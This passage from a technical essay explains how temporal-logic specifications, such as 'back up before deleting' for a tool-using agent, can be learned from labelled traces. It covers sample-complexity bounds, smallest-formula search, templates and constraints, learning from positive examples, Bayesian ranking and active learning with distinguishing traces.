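*Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor* (Kanade, 2017) gives a short proof. A formula with an error of at least ε fits one random labelled trace with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such formulas, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm), which is at most δ by the bound on m.

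For example, 5.1 million formulas with exactly nine syntax-tree nodes can be built from b, d, ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨ and U. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound for this set is 369 traces. Including all smaller formulas, among them the backup rule, raises it only to 372, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|. Allowing a tenth node adds about 40 traces.

The guarantee covers every consistent formula in H, not just the smallest. Preferring small formulas helps keep H small because a smallest-formula learner never returns a formula larger than the intended rule. In *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) prove a corresponding result for description logics, which are formal languages for defining categories of things. When their program searches for a fitting definition in order of increasing size, the number of examples it needs grows only linearly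 with the size of the target. They also prove for one such logic that learners that always return the most specific or the most general fitting definition have no guarantee with polynomially many examples.

This matters for safety because a cautious user might ask for the strictest formula that fits the sample. In full LTL, that formula accepts only the positive traces in the sample. It would reject every new acceptable run, so its error could be large even after many labels.

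The bound requires only that some formula in H fits the sample, not that H contains the intended rule. A learned formula can therefore have a small error even if LTL can't express the rule exactly. But the bound limits only how often the formula is wrong, and a rare error may be the one that matters most. Suppose the agent deletes without a backup in one run out of 1,000. A sample of 369 independent runs has about a 69% chance of containing no such run. If all the other runs are acceptable, the formula "true" fits every label in such a sample. Its error is 0.001, well below the permitted 0.05, yet it misses every violation.

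Lowering ε requires many more traces. For the same 5.1 million formulas, an error below 0.001 requires more than 18,400. The bound also assumes that the traces are independent. Repeated runs of one task may be nearly identical, so 18,400 recorded runs may be equivalent to far fewer independent traces.

A user can instead draw traces from a distribution in which dangerous situations are common, for example by giving the agent tasks in which the backup tool often fails. The bound then applies to runs of those tasks, but it gives little information about ordinary use. It also stops applying when the agent's behaviour changes, for example because developers update the agent or train it to satisfy the learned formula. If a kind of run never occurs under the distribution that produced the sample, one formula consistent with the sample can accept it while another rejects it, and drawing more traces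 from that distribution will never show which is correct.

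## How the smallest consistent formula departs from the intended rule

For the four-trace sample, the SAT search returned F d → b ("if you ever delete, begin with a backup"), although the labeller was applying the backup rule. Adding labels one at a time shows what the learner gets wrong and how many labels it takes to correct each mistake.

### From four labels to seven

The labeller now accepts ∅{b}{d}∅^ω, which rules out F d → b because the backup comes only in the second step. No other formula of size four fitted the first four labels, so the search moves to size five.

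There, several formulas fit all five labels. They include the intended rule ¬(¬b U d), the formula F d → F b ("if you ever delete, back up at some point"), and (¬b U d) → b. We can check all three by hand:

- On the rejected traces {d}∅^ω and ∅{d}∅^ω, the agent deletes and never backs up. So ¬b U d and F d are true, b and F b are false, and all three formulas are false.
- On ∅^ω, the agent never deletes. So ¬b U d and F d are false, and all three formulas are true.
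- On {b}{d}∅^ω and ∅{b}{d}∅^ω, a backup comes before the only deletion. So ¬b U d is false, which makes ¬(¬b U d) and (¬b U d) → b true, and F b is true, which makes F d → F b true.

Checking the other formulas of size five gives two more meanings, for a total of five. Each remaining solution, such as ¬((b → d) U d), is equivalent to one of these five.

| Smallest formula | Meaning | Further label that rules it out |
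|---|---|---|
| ¬(¬b U d) | no deletion before a backup | none: this is the intended rule |
| (¬b U d) → b | the same, but a backup and a deletion may occur together in the first step | none that this agent can produce |
| F d → F b | if the agent ever deletes, it backs up at some point | {d}{b}∅^ω, rejected |
| F d → (F d U b) | if the agent ever deletes, its first backup comes at most one step after its last deletion | {d}{b}∅^ω, rejected |
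| (d ∨ X d) → b | if the agent deletes in the first two steps, it begins with a backup | ∅∅{d}∅^ω, rejected |

Enforcing F d → F b would be useless. Like F b, it is a liveness property, so a monitor built on it never raises an alarm, even if the agent deletes everything. After the first backup, the monitor's verdict is permanently "true".

F d → (F d U b) is also a liveness property. It is false on {d}∅{b}∅^ω, where the backup comes two steps after the deletion, but true on {d}∅{b}{d}∅^ω, so an agent that backs up late can still satisfy the formula by deleting something else afterwards.

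If the labeller rejects {d}{b}∅^ω, that rules out both of these formulas but not (d ∨ X d) → b. For this agent, the remaining formula forbids the same deletions as the backup rule in the first two steps and none after that. Rejecting ∅∅{d}∅^ω rules it out too.

After seven labels, every remaining formula is equivalent to either ¬(¬b U d) or (¬b U d) → b. These two differ only when a backup and a deletion coincide in the first step, which cannot happen with an agent that takes one action at a time. Whichever formula the solver finds first is therefore equivalent to the intended rule for this agent. The difference would matter if developers later let the agent make two tool calls in one step, because an agent that backs up and deletes in its first step breaks the intended rule but satisfies (¬b U d) → b.

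### Kinds of departure

The wrong formulas fitted the sampled traces because of features those traces shared. In the first four, the only accepted run with a deletion happened to start with its backup, so a formula about the first step was enough to fit them. A formula tied to particular steps can be too strict, like F d → b, or too permissive, like (d ∨ X d) → b.

F d → F b omits the order of events because, in every trace up to the fifth, the agent either backed up before deleting or never backed up at all. The formula accepts every trace that the backup rule accepts, and also those in which the backup comes too late.

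#### Incidental features

Sometimes the learned formula describes something unrelated to the labeller's reason. In an example from *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, a robot moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. The developer accepts a run in which the robot starts in A and then stays in B, and rejects one in which it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. The formula A ∧ X(G B), "start in A, then stay in B for ever", fits both labels. It is too strict, because it rejects a robot that patrols between A and B without entering R.

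A learner that looks for a smallest formula would do worse. The proposition A, "the robot starts in A", also fits and has size one. It wrongly rejects a robot that stays in B and wrongly accepts one that starts in A and drives straight into R. If the developer also accepts a run spent entirely in B, the smallest formula becomes X B, "the robot is in B in the second step", which also fits only by coincidence. The intended rule G ¬R, "never enter R", becomes a smallest formula only after the developer accepts a run spent entirely in A as well, which raises the minimum size to three. Even then it ties with X ¬R, which checks only the second step.

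#### Features that all runs share

The same paper describes a program in which two processes take turns using a critical section, code that only one may execute at a time. Each process loops through five labelled lines. In the first, a1, it does unrelated work. It then raises a flag, waits until the other process's flag is down, enters the critical section cs, and lowers its flag. An analyst wants to recover the rule G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), "the two processes are never in the critical section together". Given an accepted run, Neider and Gavran's tool may return a1₀, which means only that process 0 starts at its first line.

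Adding more accepted runs doesn't rule out a1₀, because a1₀ is true at the start of every run of the program. Neider and Roy point out that the smallest formula for accepted traces alone is "true", which every trace satisfies. Neider and Gavran's learner has no constant of size one, so it returns a1₀ instead. This rule is far too permissive, since it accepts every run that starts normally, whatever happens afterwards.

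The intended rule is also true on every run, because each process raises its flag before checking the other's. G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁) and a1₀ are therefore both consistent with the program's own runs, and a1₀ is smaller. According to the paper, a learner required to return a formula that starts with G may still return G F a1₀, "process 0 returns to its first line infinitely often".

A defect in the program does produce bad runs, in which both processes raise their flags and then wait for each other forever. A rejected run of this kind rules out a1₀, because a1₀ holds at the start of every run, including this one. The analyst now wants G(a3₀ → F cs₀), where a3 is the waiting line, which means "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually enters the critical section". A learner restricted to formulas of this shape may return G(a3₀ → F a1₀) instead. This formula is nearly right, although the paper calls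 it unintuitive. A waiting process can return to its first line only through the critical section, so the two formulas disagree only on runs in which process 0 enters the critical section and never returns to its first line.

Roy and Huang found many such near-equivalences in simulated environments. In their taxi environment, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and deliver then or later" agree on every possible run, because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up. The most thorough version of their learner always ended with a formula that agreed with the target on every possible run, but that formula was the target itself in only 30 of 80 cases. When runs could be arbitrary traces, it returned the target formula in 85 of 100 cases.

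A formula of this kind is harmless while the environment stays the same. For example, if the deletion tool refuses to run until a backup exists, every run obeys the backup rule, and no label can show that the labeller cares about it. If an update later removes the check, a monitor using the learned formula may allow the first deletion without a backup.

#### Conditions that never vary

Many rules apply only under a condition. The backup rule requires a backup only if the agent deletes something. If the agent in the sample makes a backup in every accepted run, nothing in the sample requires the learned formula to include that condition. For this agent, ¬d U b means "obey the backup rule, and back up at some point", so it fits every such sample. It has size four, so the search stops before reaching ¬(¬b U d) at size five. The learned formula is then stricter than the intended rule or differs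 from it in some other way. For instance, ¬d U b rejects an agent that does nothing. In the running example, the accepted trace ∅^ω rules out ¬d U b.

A condition that never becomes true in the sample causes the opposite error, a formula that is too permissive. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives the standard example of G(req → F grant), "every request is eventually granted", which is true on any trace without requests. Suppose the labeller's rule also says that the agent must delete nothing after an alarm, but no sampled run contains an alarm. This clause doesn't affect the labels, so a formula without it fits just as well and is usually smaller, but allows the agent to delete things after an alarm.

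Good behaviour can also leave a clause of the intended rule undetermined. Bacchiani describes a path on which an agent satisfies "after *act*, eventually *reset*" by never triggering *act*. Such runs contain no evidence about what should follow *act*, however many of them a labeller accepts.

#### Rules that LTL cannot express

Suppose the labeller wants a backup in the first step and in every second step after that. LTL cannot express this rule, but for any finite sample labelled by it, some LTL formula fits. If the labeller accepts ({b}∅)^ω and {b}^ω and rejects ∅^ω and {b}∅^ω, one of the smallest consistent formulas is G F b, "back up infinitely often". This is too permissive, since it accepts an agent that backs up once every thousand steps. If the labeller accepts only {b}^ω and rejects only {b}∅^ω, the smallest consistent formulas include G b, "back up in every step", which is too strict.

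Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, extend the SAT search to PSL, an industrial standard that adds regular expressions to LTL and can count steps in this way. Suppose p is true for the first 2n steps of one trace and the first 2n + 1 steps of another, and in both is then false for one step and true from then on. Roy et al. show that every LTL formula that separates the two traces has size at least 2n, while a PSL formula of constant size can separate them.

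The printed PSL formula, (p ∘ p)* ↦ X p, reverses the labels. It means that whenever p is true for an even number of steps from the start, p is also true at the next step, which fails on the first trace and holds on the second. Putting ¬ in front corrects the formula and increases its size by one, so the comparison still holds. An LTL learner in this situation would return a long formula about the exact position of the gap, although the labeller cared only whether the first stretch had even or odd length.

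### Are smaller formulas likelier to be right?

Researchers still usually defend small formulas as more readable, as Fahim and colleagues do in 2026. Roy and colleagues go further, writing that small formulas "tend to provide good generalization", and *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) relies on a size limit to prevent overfitting.

The experiments by Roy and colleagues only modestly support this claim. They generated 390 samples from common PSL formulas. Their learner finished on about 171 within the time limit and recovered the exact original formula for 40. Some of the other answers may have been equivalent formulas written differently, but Roy and colleagues don't report how many.

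The bound from the previous section gives the claim a sound basis, because few formulas are small. But the bound depends only on the number of formulas, not their length. If someone fixed a list of 5.1 million very long formulas before seeing the sample, 369 traces would still be enough for the same guarantee.

The well-known "Occam's Razor" result by Blumer and colleagues has the same feature. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains, Blumer and colleagues measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the bit string assigned to it. Few strings are short, but whoever designs the code can assign a short one to any hypothesis, including a very long formula.

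Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, concludes that learning theory justifies a preference for simple classes of hypotheses, not for simple hypotheses within a class. The theory's guarantee is also relative to the chosen class, so prior knowledge has to limit how far one simplifies the class. A 2026 sequel with the same main title defends accepting a worse fit in return for simplicity. The noise-tolerant MaxSAT learner makes that trade, but an exact learner never does.

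For LTL, this means that searching formulas up to size five needs fewer traces than searching up to size nine. When F d → b and ¬(¬b U d) both fit the traces, F d → b has a slightly better bound on its error because it is smaller. This does not imply that it is more likely to be the labeller's rule, since a formula can have a tiny error without being the intended rule.

In Roy and Huang's simulated environments, a less thorough version of their learner stopped 135 times at a formula that disagreed with the target on some possible run. Testing each of these formulas on up to 300 random runs found a disagreement for only 21 of them. The others disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs.

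If the labels are correct and the choice of traces didn't depend on the intended rule, every consistent formula predicts all the labels with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the labels then don't change the relative odds of any two consistent formulas. Someone who thought beforehand that the backup rule was four times as likely as F d → b should still think so after the first four labels, even though the backup rule is the larger formula. A preference for the smaller formula has to come from a belief about the labeller, namely that people tend to have in mind rules that are short in the learner's language.

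That belief is doubtful for rules with conditions and exceptions, since each one adds to the formula's size. Engineers use F p₁ → (¬p₀ U p₁) as a standard pattern, even though the shorter ¬p₀ U p₁ agrees with it on most random traces. A search for the smallest formula tends to leave out such conditions whenever the shorter formula also fits the sample.

### How size depends on the operators

The choice of basic operators changes the size of a rule, and therefore the number of labels a learner needs. The table shows how many labels the running example needs, with Neider and Gavran's eight operators and with some alternatives, before every smallest formula means the backup rule for this agent. The labels follow the order used above: the original four, then ∅{b}{d}∅^ω, {d}{b}∅^ω and ∅∅{d}∅^ω.

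| Operators and measure of size | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| the eight operators, counting distinct subformulas | 7 |
| the eight operators, counting nodes of the syntax tree | 6 |
| the eight operators and R, counting distinct subformulas | 5 |
| Camacho and McIlraith's definition, with R and with ¬d counted as one unit (traces cut to three steps) | 4 |

Counting tree nodes reduces the number of labels needed by one, because (¬b U d) → b and (d ∨ X d) → b each repeat a proposition and so have six nodes. Only ¬(¬b U d) and F d → F b remain at size five, and the sixth label distinguishes them. If R is available as an operator, five labels are enough, because the fifth rules out F d → b, the only remaining formula that is the same size as b R ¬d but has a different meaning.

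The labeller's rule and the behaviour are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the notation. If we give the learner a single operator for "the second thing never happens before the first", the backup rule has size three, and the learner returns it from the original four labels. A different choice of operators can just as easily favour a wrong formula. If we instead add an operator for "if the first thing ever happens, so does the second", F d → F b has size three, and the learner returns that from the same four labels. Adding this operator need not be a mistake, because some labellers may want that rule. Roy and Huang, for example, use F a → F b as one of their targets.

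Formula size is therefore a good guide to the labeller's intention when the operators match the concepts the labeller uses and the sample rules out the other formulas that are no larger than the intended one. Users assume the first condition when they choose the operators, before learning starts, and can meet the second by collecting the right traces.

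## Restricting and ranking the candidate formulas

Choosing the operators is one way to give a learner information that the labels don't contain. A user can also write part of the formula, restrict its grammar, state preferences, add a hint in plain English, or assign each formula a probability. Correct information reduces the number of labels the learner needs. If the information is wrong, the learner may find no formula, which the user will notice, or return a wrong formula that fits every label.

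### Templates and sketches

A template is a formula with some propositions left blank, such as ¬(¬y U x), "x never happens before y". With the propositions b and d, this template has four completions. The single accepted trace {b}{d}∅^ω rules out all of them except the backup rule, whereas the unrestricted search needed seven labels. Texada, a tool from 2015, fills in templates this way using only accepted runs. Because a template has finitely many completions, Texada can handle traces with thousands of events, far longer than the SAT search can handle.

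A user who chooses a wrong template may or may not find out. No completion of G(x → F y) fits the original four labels, so the user learns that something is wrong. The template F x → F y does have a completion that fits, F d → F b, but this formula accepts a backup made after the deletion, and the user gets no sign that the template was a poor choice.

Lutz and colleagues allow larger gaps in their sketches, where a hole can stand for a one-place operator, a two-place operator or a whole subformula of any size. The encoding fixes the labels and children of the known nodes, and the solver chooses the rest. For example, if node i is missing a one-place operator, exactly one of x(i, ¬), x(i, X), x(i, F) and x(i, G) must be true.

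Some sketches have no consistent completion, and searching through ever larger subformulas for one would never end. Lutz and colleagues therefore first check whether a completion exists. For this check, the solver chooses only the hole's truth value at each position of each trace. It must choose the same value at two positions if the traces are identical from there on. If suitable values exist, a formula that lists differences between traces can produce them, so the sketch has a completion.

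The sketch G(?) fails this check on the running example, although "always" seems a natural way to begin a safety rule. The search on the four traces showed that no formula G φ can accept {b}{d}∅^ω and reject {d}∅^ω. Lutz and colleagues describe the same problem with another sample but overlook a similar problem in their introduction. There the sketch is G(p → ?), the accepted trace is ({p}{q})^ω and the rejected one is {q}^ω. Since p is never true on {q}^ω, every completion accepts that trace.

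The sketching experiments used 1,196 samples from twelve common patterns, with each sketch made by removing part of the correct pattern. When one operator was removed, the better algorithm recovered the pattern in 97.9% of runs. When the removed part was a subformula that made up about half of the pattern or more, it recovered the pattern in 54.9% of runs and timed out in 289. The experiments did not test what happens when a user sketches the wrong formula, because every sketch came from the correct pattern.

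### Constraints and objectives in ATLAS

A sketch cannot express a condition such as "no temporal operators inside the G". ATLAS, the tool described in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, accepts such conditions as first-order logic formulas about the nodes of the syntax graph and the links from each node to its children. To learn a formula of the form G(φ → F ψ), the user requires the root to be G, its child to be → and the right child of → to be F, then forbids temporal operators in φ and ψ. The user can also state and prioritise objectives, such as using certain propositions as often as possible.

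ATLAS translates the labels, conditions and objectives into a MaxSAT problem through AlloyMax, a modelling language for relations. Each possible link between two nodes becomes a true-or-false variable, the labels and conditions become hard clauses, and the objectives become soft clauses. ATLAS encodes φ U ψ using its short equivalence with ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). To avoid the false solutions on loops, it also requires ψ to be true at some position from the current one onwards wherever φ U ψ holds.

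By default, ATLAS minimises the number of links, which can give a different formula from minimising the number of nodes (distinct subformulas). For example, ¬(¬b U d) and (d ∨ X d) → b both have five nodes, but the first has four links and the second has five. The user also sets a maximum number of nodes, and ATLAS cannot find a formula that needs more.

In the program with two processes and a critical section, a learner restricted to the shape G(φ → F ψ) could return G(a3₀ → F a1₀), which means "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually returns to its first line". The analyst rules this out by requiring ψ to be a line that comes after φ in the program. Only the critical section cs and the line a4 come after the waiting line a3. ATLAS then returns the intended G(a3₀ → F cs₀), though the constraint also allows G(a3₀ → F a4₀).

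The analyst obtains G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁) by asking for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and uses cs₀ and cs₁ as many times as possible. But this requires knowing beforehand that the rule concerns these two propositions, which is much of the answer.

Three further case studies use constraints for different purposes:

- For a voting machine, ATLAS lists rules of the form G φ. One of them is that someone may select a candidate only while the voter is in the booth.
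- For a robot arm, it keeps as much as possible of an old specification, "reach green and avoid red", and adds "reach blue" to fit new demonstrations.
- For a radiation machine, it loosens "in X-ray mode, the spreader is in place" so that the rule applies only when the beam fires.

The constraints in the last case allow only extra conditions before the arrow and extra alternatives after it, so the new rule accepts every trace that the old one accepted. If the labeller rejects one of those traces, no formula satisfies both the constraints and that label.

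The benchmark compares ATLAS with Flie (Neider and Gavran) and LTL-Sketcher (Lutz and colleagues). A tool solved a problem if it found one of the expected formulas within 180 seconds. Flie listed solutions until it reached an expected one, while LTL-Sketcher had one attempt with the closest sketch it could express.

| Task | Problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTL-Sketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process program | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
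| Voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Loosening a rule | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

ATLAS was at least as fast as Flie on 417 of the 485 problems without constraints, including those on which both timed out. For the problems with constraints, the researchers already knew which formulas they wanted when they wrote the constraints. The table is therefore good evidence that a suitable constraint leads quickly to the intended formula, but it does not show whether users can think of one.

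### Building the template into the search

Adding a constraint can also slow down a general solver. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) ran ATLAS on samples from 60 hardware specifications with a three-minute limit. ATLAS found a formula for 33 without a template but only 22 with one. Their own tool, GR1MINE, found a formula for all 60.

GR(1) formulas, which engineers use to generate controllers automatically, have the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system behaves like that". Each side can restrict the first step, restrict each pair of consecutive steps, and require certain conditions to be true infinitely often. GR1MINE fixes these temporal parts in advance, so the solver never has to search over temporal operators. For an "infinitely often" condition, written G F φ, it only requires φ to be true somewhere in the loop.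 The comparison with ATLAS somewhat favours GR1MINE, because the template for ATLAS contained only the "infinitely often" parts.

The user has to know which propositions the environment controls and that the intended rule fits the template. GR1MINE returned no formula for 22 of 60 further specifications that did not fit the template. For the other 38, it returned a GR(1) formula that fits all 40 labelled traces but may not be equivalent to the original specification.

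The backup rule doesn't fit the template either. The traces ∅{b}∅{d}∅^ω and ∅{d}∅{b}∅^ω begin with the same step, contain the same pairs of neighbouring steps and end in the same loop, so every GR(1) formula has the same value on both. But the rule accepts the first trace and rejects the second.

### A grammar for safety rules

A user who knows only that the intended rule is a safety property can restrict the learner to the formulas in the test by Zhu and colleagues. These apply ¬ only to propositions and otherwise use ∧, ∨, X, G and R. In the SAT encoding, we leave out the labels F, U and →, because → contains a hidden negation, and add R. For every node i and possible child j, we also require

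(x(i, ¬) ∧ l(i, j)) → (x(j, b) ∨ x(j, d)).

In this grammar, the original four labels already give the backup rule. As before, the formula must contain both b and d. It must also contain ¬, because without negation every formula in the grammar is false on ∅^ω. It needs another operator to join b and d, so its size is at least four. That leaves eight formulas of size four to check, ignoring the order of operands for ∧ and ∨.

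| Formula | Label that rules it out |
|---|---|
| b R ¬d | none |
| b ∨ ¬d | ∅{d}∅^ω, rejected |
| b ∧ ¬d, ¬d R b, ¬b ∧ d, ¬b R d | ∅^ω, accepted |
| ¬b ∨ d, d R ¬b | {b}{d}∅^ω, accepted |

The only formula of size four that fits is b R ¬d, the intended backup rule. From the same labels, the original search returned F d → b. That formula also expresses a safety property and can be written in the grammar as b ∨ G ¬d, but its size rises from four to five, while the size of the backup rule falls from five to four. In this case, the search finds the right rule because the grammar changes the sizes of the formulas, even though the wrong rule can still be expressed.

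Restricting the candidates to safety formulas does harm when the intended rule is not a safety property. Suppose the labeller wants the agent to eventually report every deletion, G(d → F r), where r means the agent sends a report. The labeller accepts ∅^ω and {d}{r}∅^ω and rejects {d}∅^ω. One of the smallest formulas in the safety grammar that fits these labels is ¬d ∨ X r, "if the agent deletes in the first step, it reports in the second".

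More labels cannot fix this, because any safety formula that rejects {d}∅^ω, where the agent deletes and never reports, sets a deadline for the report. It rejects that trace because of some finite prefix {d}∅ⁿ, so it also rejects {d}∅ⁿ{r}∅^ω, where the agent reports after n idle steps, as the intended rule allows. If the labeller accepts a trace with a report after the deadline, the new formula needs a later deadline and is usually larger.

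Zhu and colleagues defend safety formulas partly because a specification often needs a deadline. That is a good reason for a labeller to choose one deliberately, but here the deadline depends only on which traces happened to be in the sample.

### Learning from acceptable traces alone

Sometimes nobody has recorded any bad behaviour, or producing it would be dangerous. The smallest consistent formula is then "true", while the strictest accepts only the sampled traces. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, combine the two aims. The user sets a maximum size n, and the learner looks for a formula φ such that

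- φ is true on every sampled trace and has size at most n,
- no other formula that meets these two conditions strictly implies φ, which would mean that it accepts some but not all of the traces that φ accepts.

Their counterexample-guided search starts with φ = "true" and an empty set of negative traces. In each round, a solver proposes a formula φ′ of size at most n that accepts the sample and rejects the negative traces found so far. There are three cases:

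- If φ′ is equivalent to φ, the program discards φ′.
- If φ′ is strictly stronger than φ, it replaces φ. The program adds a trace that the old φ accepts and φ′ rejects to the negative traces.
- Otherwise, some trace satisfies φ′ but not φ, and the program adds that trace to the negative ones, which rules out φ′.

The search ends when the solver finds no further candidate. The program generates all the negative traces itself, so some of them may be acceptable to the person who supplied the sample.

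Suppose the sample contains ∅^ω and {b}{d}∅^ω, and n is three. One correct answer is then X ¬b, "the agent makes no backup in the second step". It is true on both traces, and no formula of size three or less that fits them is strictly stronger. But it rejects an agent that waits one step, backs up and then deletes, only because neither recorded run had a backup in the second step. A larger n allows stricter formulas, which may forbid even more, while a smaller n may allow real violations, and the labels give no indication of which n is right.

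A second version of the search uses the solver to look directly for a trace that φ accepts and φ′ rejects. In theory, such a trace can be doubly exponentially long in n. Roy and colleagues limited the trace to eight steps, which makes the search practical but loses the guarantee.

They tested both versions on twelve common patterns, using 10,000 accepted ten-step traces per pattern and n = 10. The second version was faster, and its formula was at least as strict as the original for five patterns, compared with three for the plain counterexample-guided search. In the remaining cases, despite the large samples, the methods found no formula that excludes everything the original pattern forbids. This agrees with Gold's 1967 theorem, which implies that no learner can identify every LTLf formula exactly from accepted traces alone.

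In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) also learned formulas from 10,000 traces of a simulated drone, generated by policies trained with reinforcement learning. One result, found in 36 seconds, was F x → G x, where x means that the drone glides without thrust, so the drone either always glides or never does. The formula may describe these flights well, but nobody had said that a drone must not switch off its engine in mid-flight. A monitor that enforced the formula would treat the first such manoeuvre as a violation.

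The method therefore needs a sample that covers the full variety of acceptable behaviour and contains nothing unacceptable. If the sample includes a bad run, every candidate formula must permit it.

### Ranking formulas by probability

A learner can rank formulas instead of excluding them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a formula φ after seeing demonstrations D is proportional to P(φ) · P(D | φ). The prior P(φ) is how plausible φ was beforehand, and the likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability that someone following φ would produce these demonstrations. Because a demonstrator chooses runs to satisfy the rule, demonstrations can change the relative odds of two consistent formulas, which labels on traces chosen independently of the rule cannot do.

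Shah and colleagues proposed such a method for robots in 2018. As *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes it, the candidates join three kinds of requirement with "and": what must always be true, what must happen eventually, and in which order things must happen. The truth values of a formula's N parts can combine in 2^N ways, and the model treats all of these as equally likely. Each extra part that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the demonstration's likelihood under the formula. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) applies a model of this type to setting a dinner table.

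Ranking formulas by likelihood tends to favour extra requirements that a search for the smallest formula would leave out. If a teacher makes a backup in all ten demonstrations, adding F b to the backup rule multiplies the likelihood by 2^10 = 1,024. Unless the prior strongly penalises the extra requirement, the learner selects a rule that requires a backup even when the agent deletes nothing.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. Let p be the probability that random actions satisfy φ, and q the rate at which the demonstrator does. Apart from this success rate, their model assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator, by the principle of maximum entropy. The likelihood of a demonstration is then its probability under random actions, multiplied by

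- q/p if the demonstration satisfies φ,
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not.

The model allows for failed demonstrations, because q may be less than 1. It excludes formulas for which q is below p, on the assumption that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. All remaining formulas start with equal probability. If all m demonstrations satisfy φ, we can set q = 1, and the score of φ is (1/p)^m.

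This helps with features that all runs share. If the program always starts at line a1, random actions satisfy a1₀ with probability 1, and the formula gets no credit for being true on every demonstration. Calculating p requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. If the deletion tool cannot run before a backup but the model omits this restriction, the learner will attribute the order of backup and deletion to the demonstrator.

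The method can also mistake the absence of an action for deliberate avoidance. A random agent that backs up, deletes or idles with equal probability at each of ten steps satisfies the backup rule about half the time but "never delete" only 1.7% of the time. After five demonstrations in which the teacher had no reason to delete anything, "never delete" therefore scores about 20 million times as high as the backup rule.

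Later work mostly improves the calculation and the search. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses decision diagrams, which store true-or-false functions compactly, to reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns learning from demonstrations into a series of problems with labelled examples, such as finding a small automaton that is consistent with all the labels. A learner for labelled traces can therefore generate the candidates, and the probabilistic model can rank them.

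## Asking for labels on traces that separate the candidates

A learner that returns a smallest formula finds the intended rule if the sample contains the right traces, but which traces are right depends on the rule the user is trying to find. An active learner avoids this circularity by comparing the candidates with each other. If two formulas in the version space differ in meaning, some trace satisfies one but not the other. A program can compute such a trace from the two formulas alone, and either label on it rules out one of them.

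### The loop

The LTLf learner by Roy and Huang lists every formula up to a chosen size that fits the labels so far, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a rival from the version space.
2. Search for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree.
3. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, have the trace labelled and discard every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival replaces it.

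The loop ends when no trace separates the hypothesis from any remaining formula. If the class contains the intended rule, correct labels never remove it, so the final hypothesis is equivalent to it. Each answer removes at least one meaning, so the number of questions is less than the number of different meanings in the class. In practice it is far smaller, because one label usually refutes many formulas.

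With the four-trace sample from the worked example and a class containing every formula of size five or less, the first hypothesis is F d → b. If the first rival is the backup rule, ¬(¬b U d), the two disagree on ∅{b}{d}∅^ω. The labeller accepts this trace, so the backup rule becomes the hypothesis. We then ask about {d}{b}∅^ω to test the rival F d → F b, and about ∅∅{d}∅^ω to test (d ∨ X d) → b. The labeller rejects both traces, and every remaining formula is equivalent to the backup rule for this agent. Earlier, we could add these three labels by hand only because we knew the rule.

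### Computing a distinguishing trace

One method translates each of the two formulas into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a finite trace step by step, is always in exactly one state, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. The product automaton runs both machines on the same trace, keeping track of their pair of states, and accepts when exactly one of them does. Any trace it accepts is a distinguishing trace, and if it accepts none, the formulas are equivalent.

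Formula progression finds the same traces without building the automata first. After each step, it replaces a formula by what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For U and R, the rules are

prog(φ U ψ, a) = prog(ψ, a) ∨ (prog(φ, a) ∧ φ U ψ),

prog(φ R ψ, a) = prog(ψ, a) ∧ (prog(φ, a) ∨ φ R ψ),

where a is the step just read. A proposition becomes "true" if it is in a and "false" otherwise. If the trace ends, any remaining formula of the form φ R ψ or G φ counts as true, and any of the form φ U ψ or F φ as false.

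The table applies this to the backup rule, b R ¬d, and its rival, F d → F b. The rival is written as G ¬d ∨ F b so that ¬ applies only to propositions.

| Trace so far | Left of b R ¬d | Left of G ¬d ∨ F b | If the trace ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, or only idle steps | b R ¬d | G ¬d ∨ F b | both true |
| {b} | true | true | both true |
| {d} | false | F b | both false |
| {d}{b} | false | true | they disagree |

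The program searches breadth-first, so it returns a shortest distinguishing trace, here {d}{b}. It doesn't extend {b}, because the two remaining formulas are identical and no continuation can distinguish them. It also visits each pair of remaining formulas only once, so idle steps add nothing. The number of pairs can be doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, but the search usually stops long before visiting that many. Roy and Huang's program first tries a fixed pool of up to 5,000 short traces, which settles most comparisons. Replacing progression with an automata tool made their runs at most 13% slower.

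The table assumes the agent takes one action at a time. Without that assumption, the search would return {b,d}, a backup and a deletion in the same step, which breaks the backup rule but satisfies F d → F b. The labeller would then have to judge a run the agent cannot produce.

For LTL over infinite traces, a Büchi automaton replaces the product automaton. It accepts the traces that satisfy one formula but not the other, so any lasso trace it accepts separates the two candidates.

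### Earlier interactive learners

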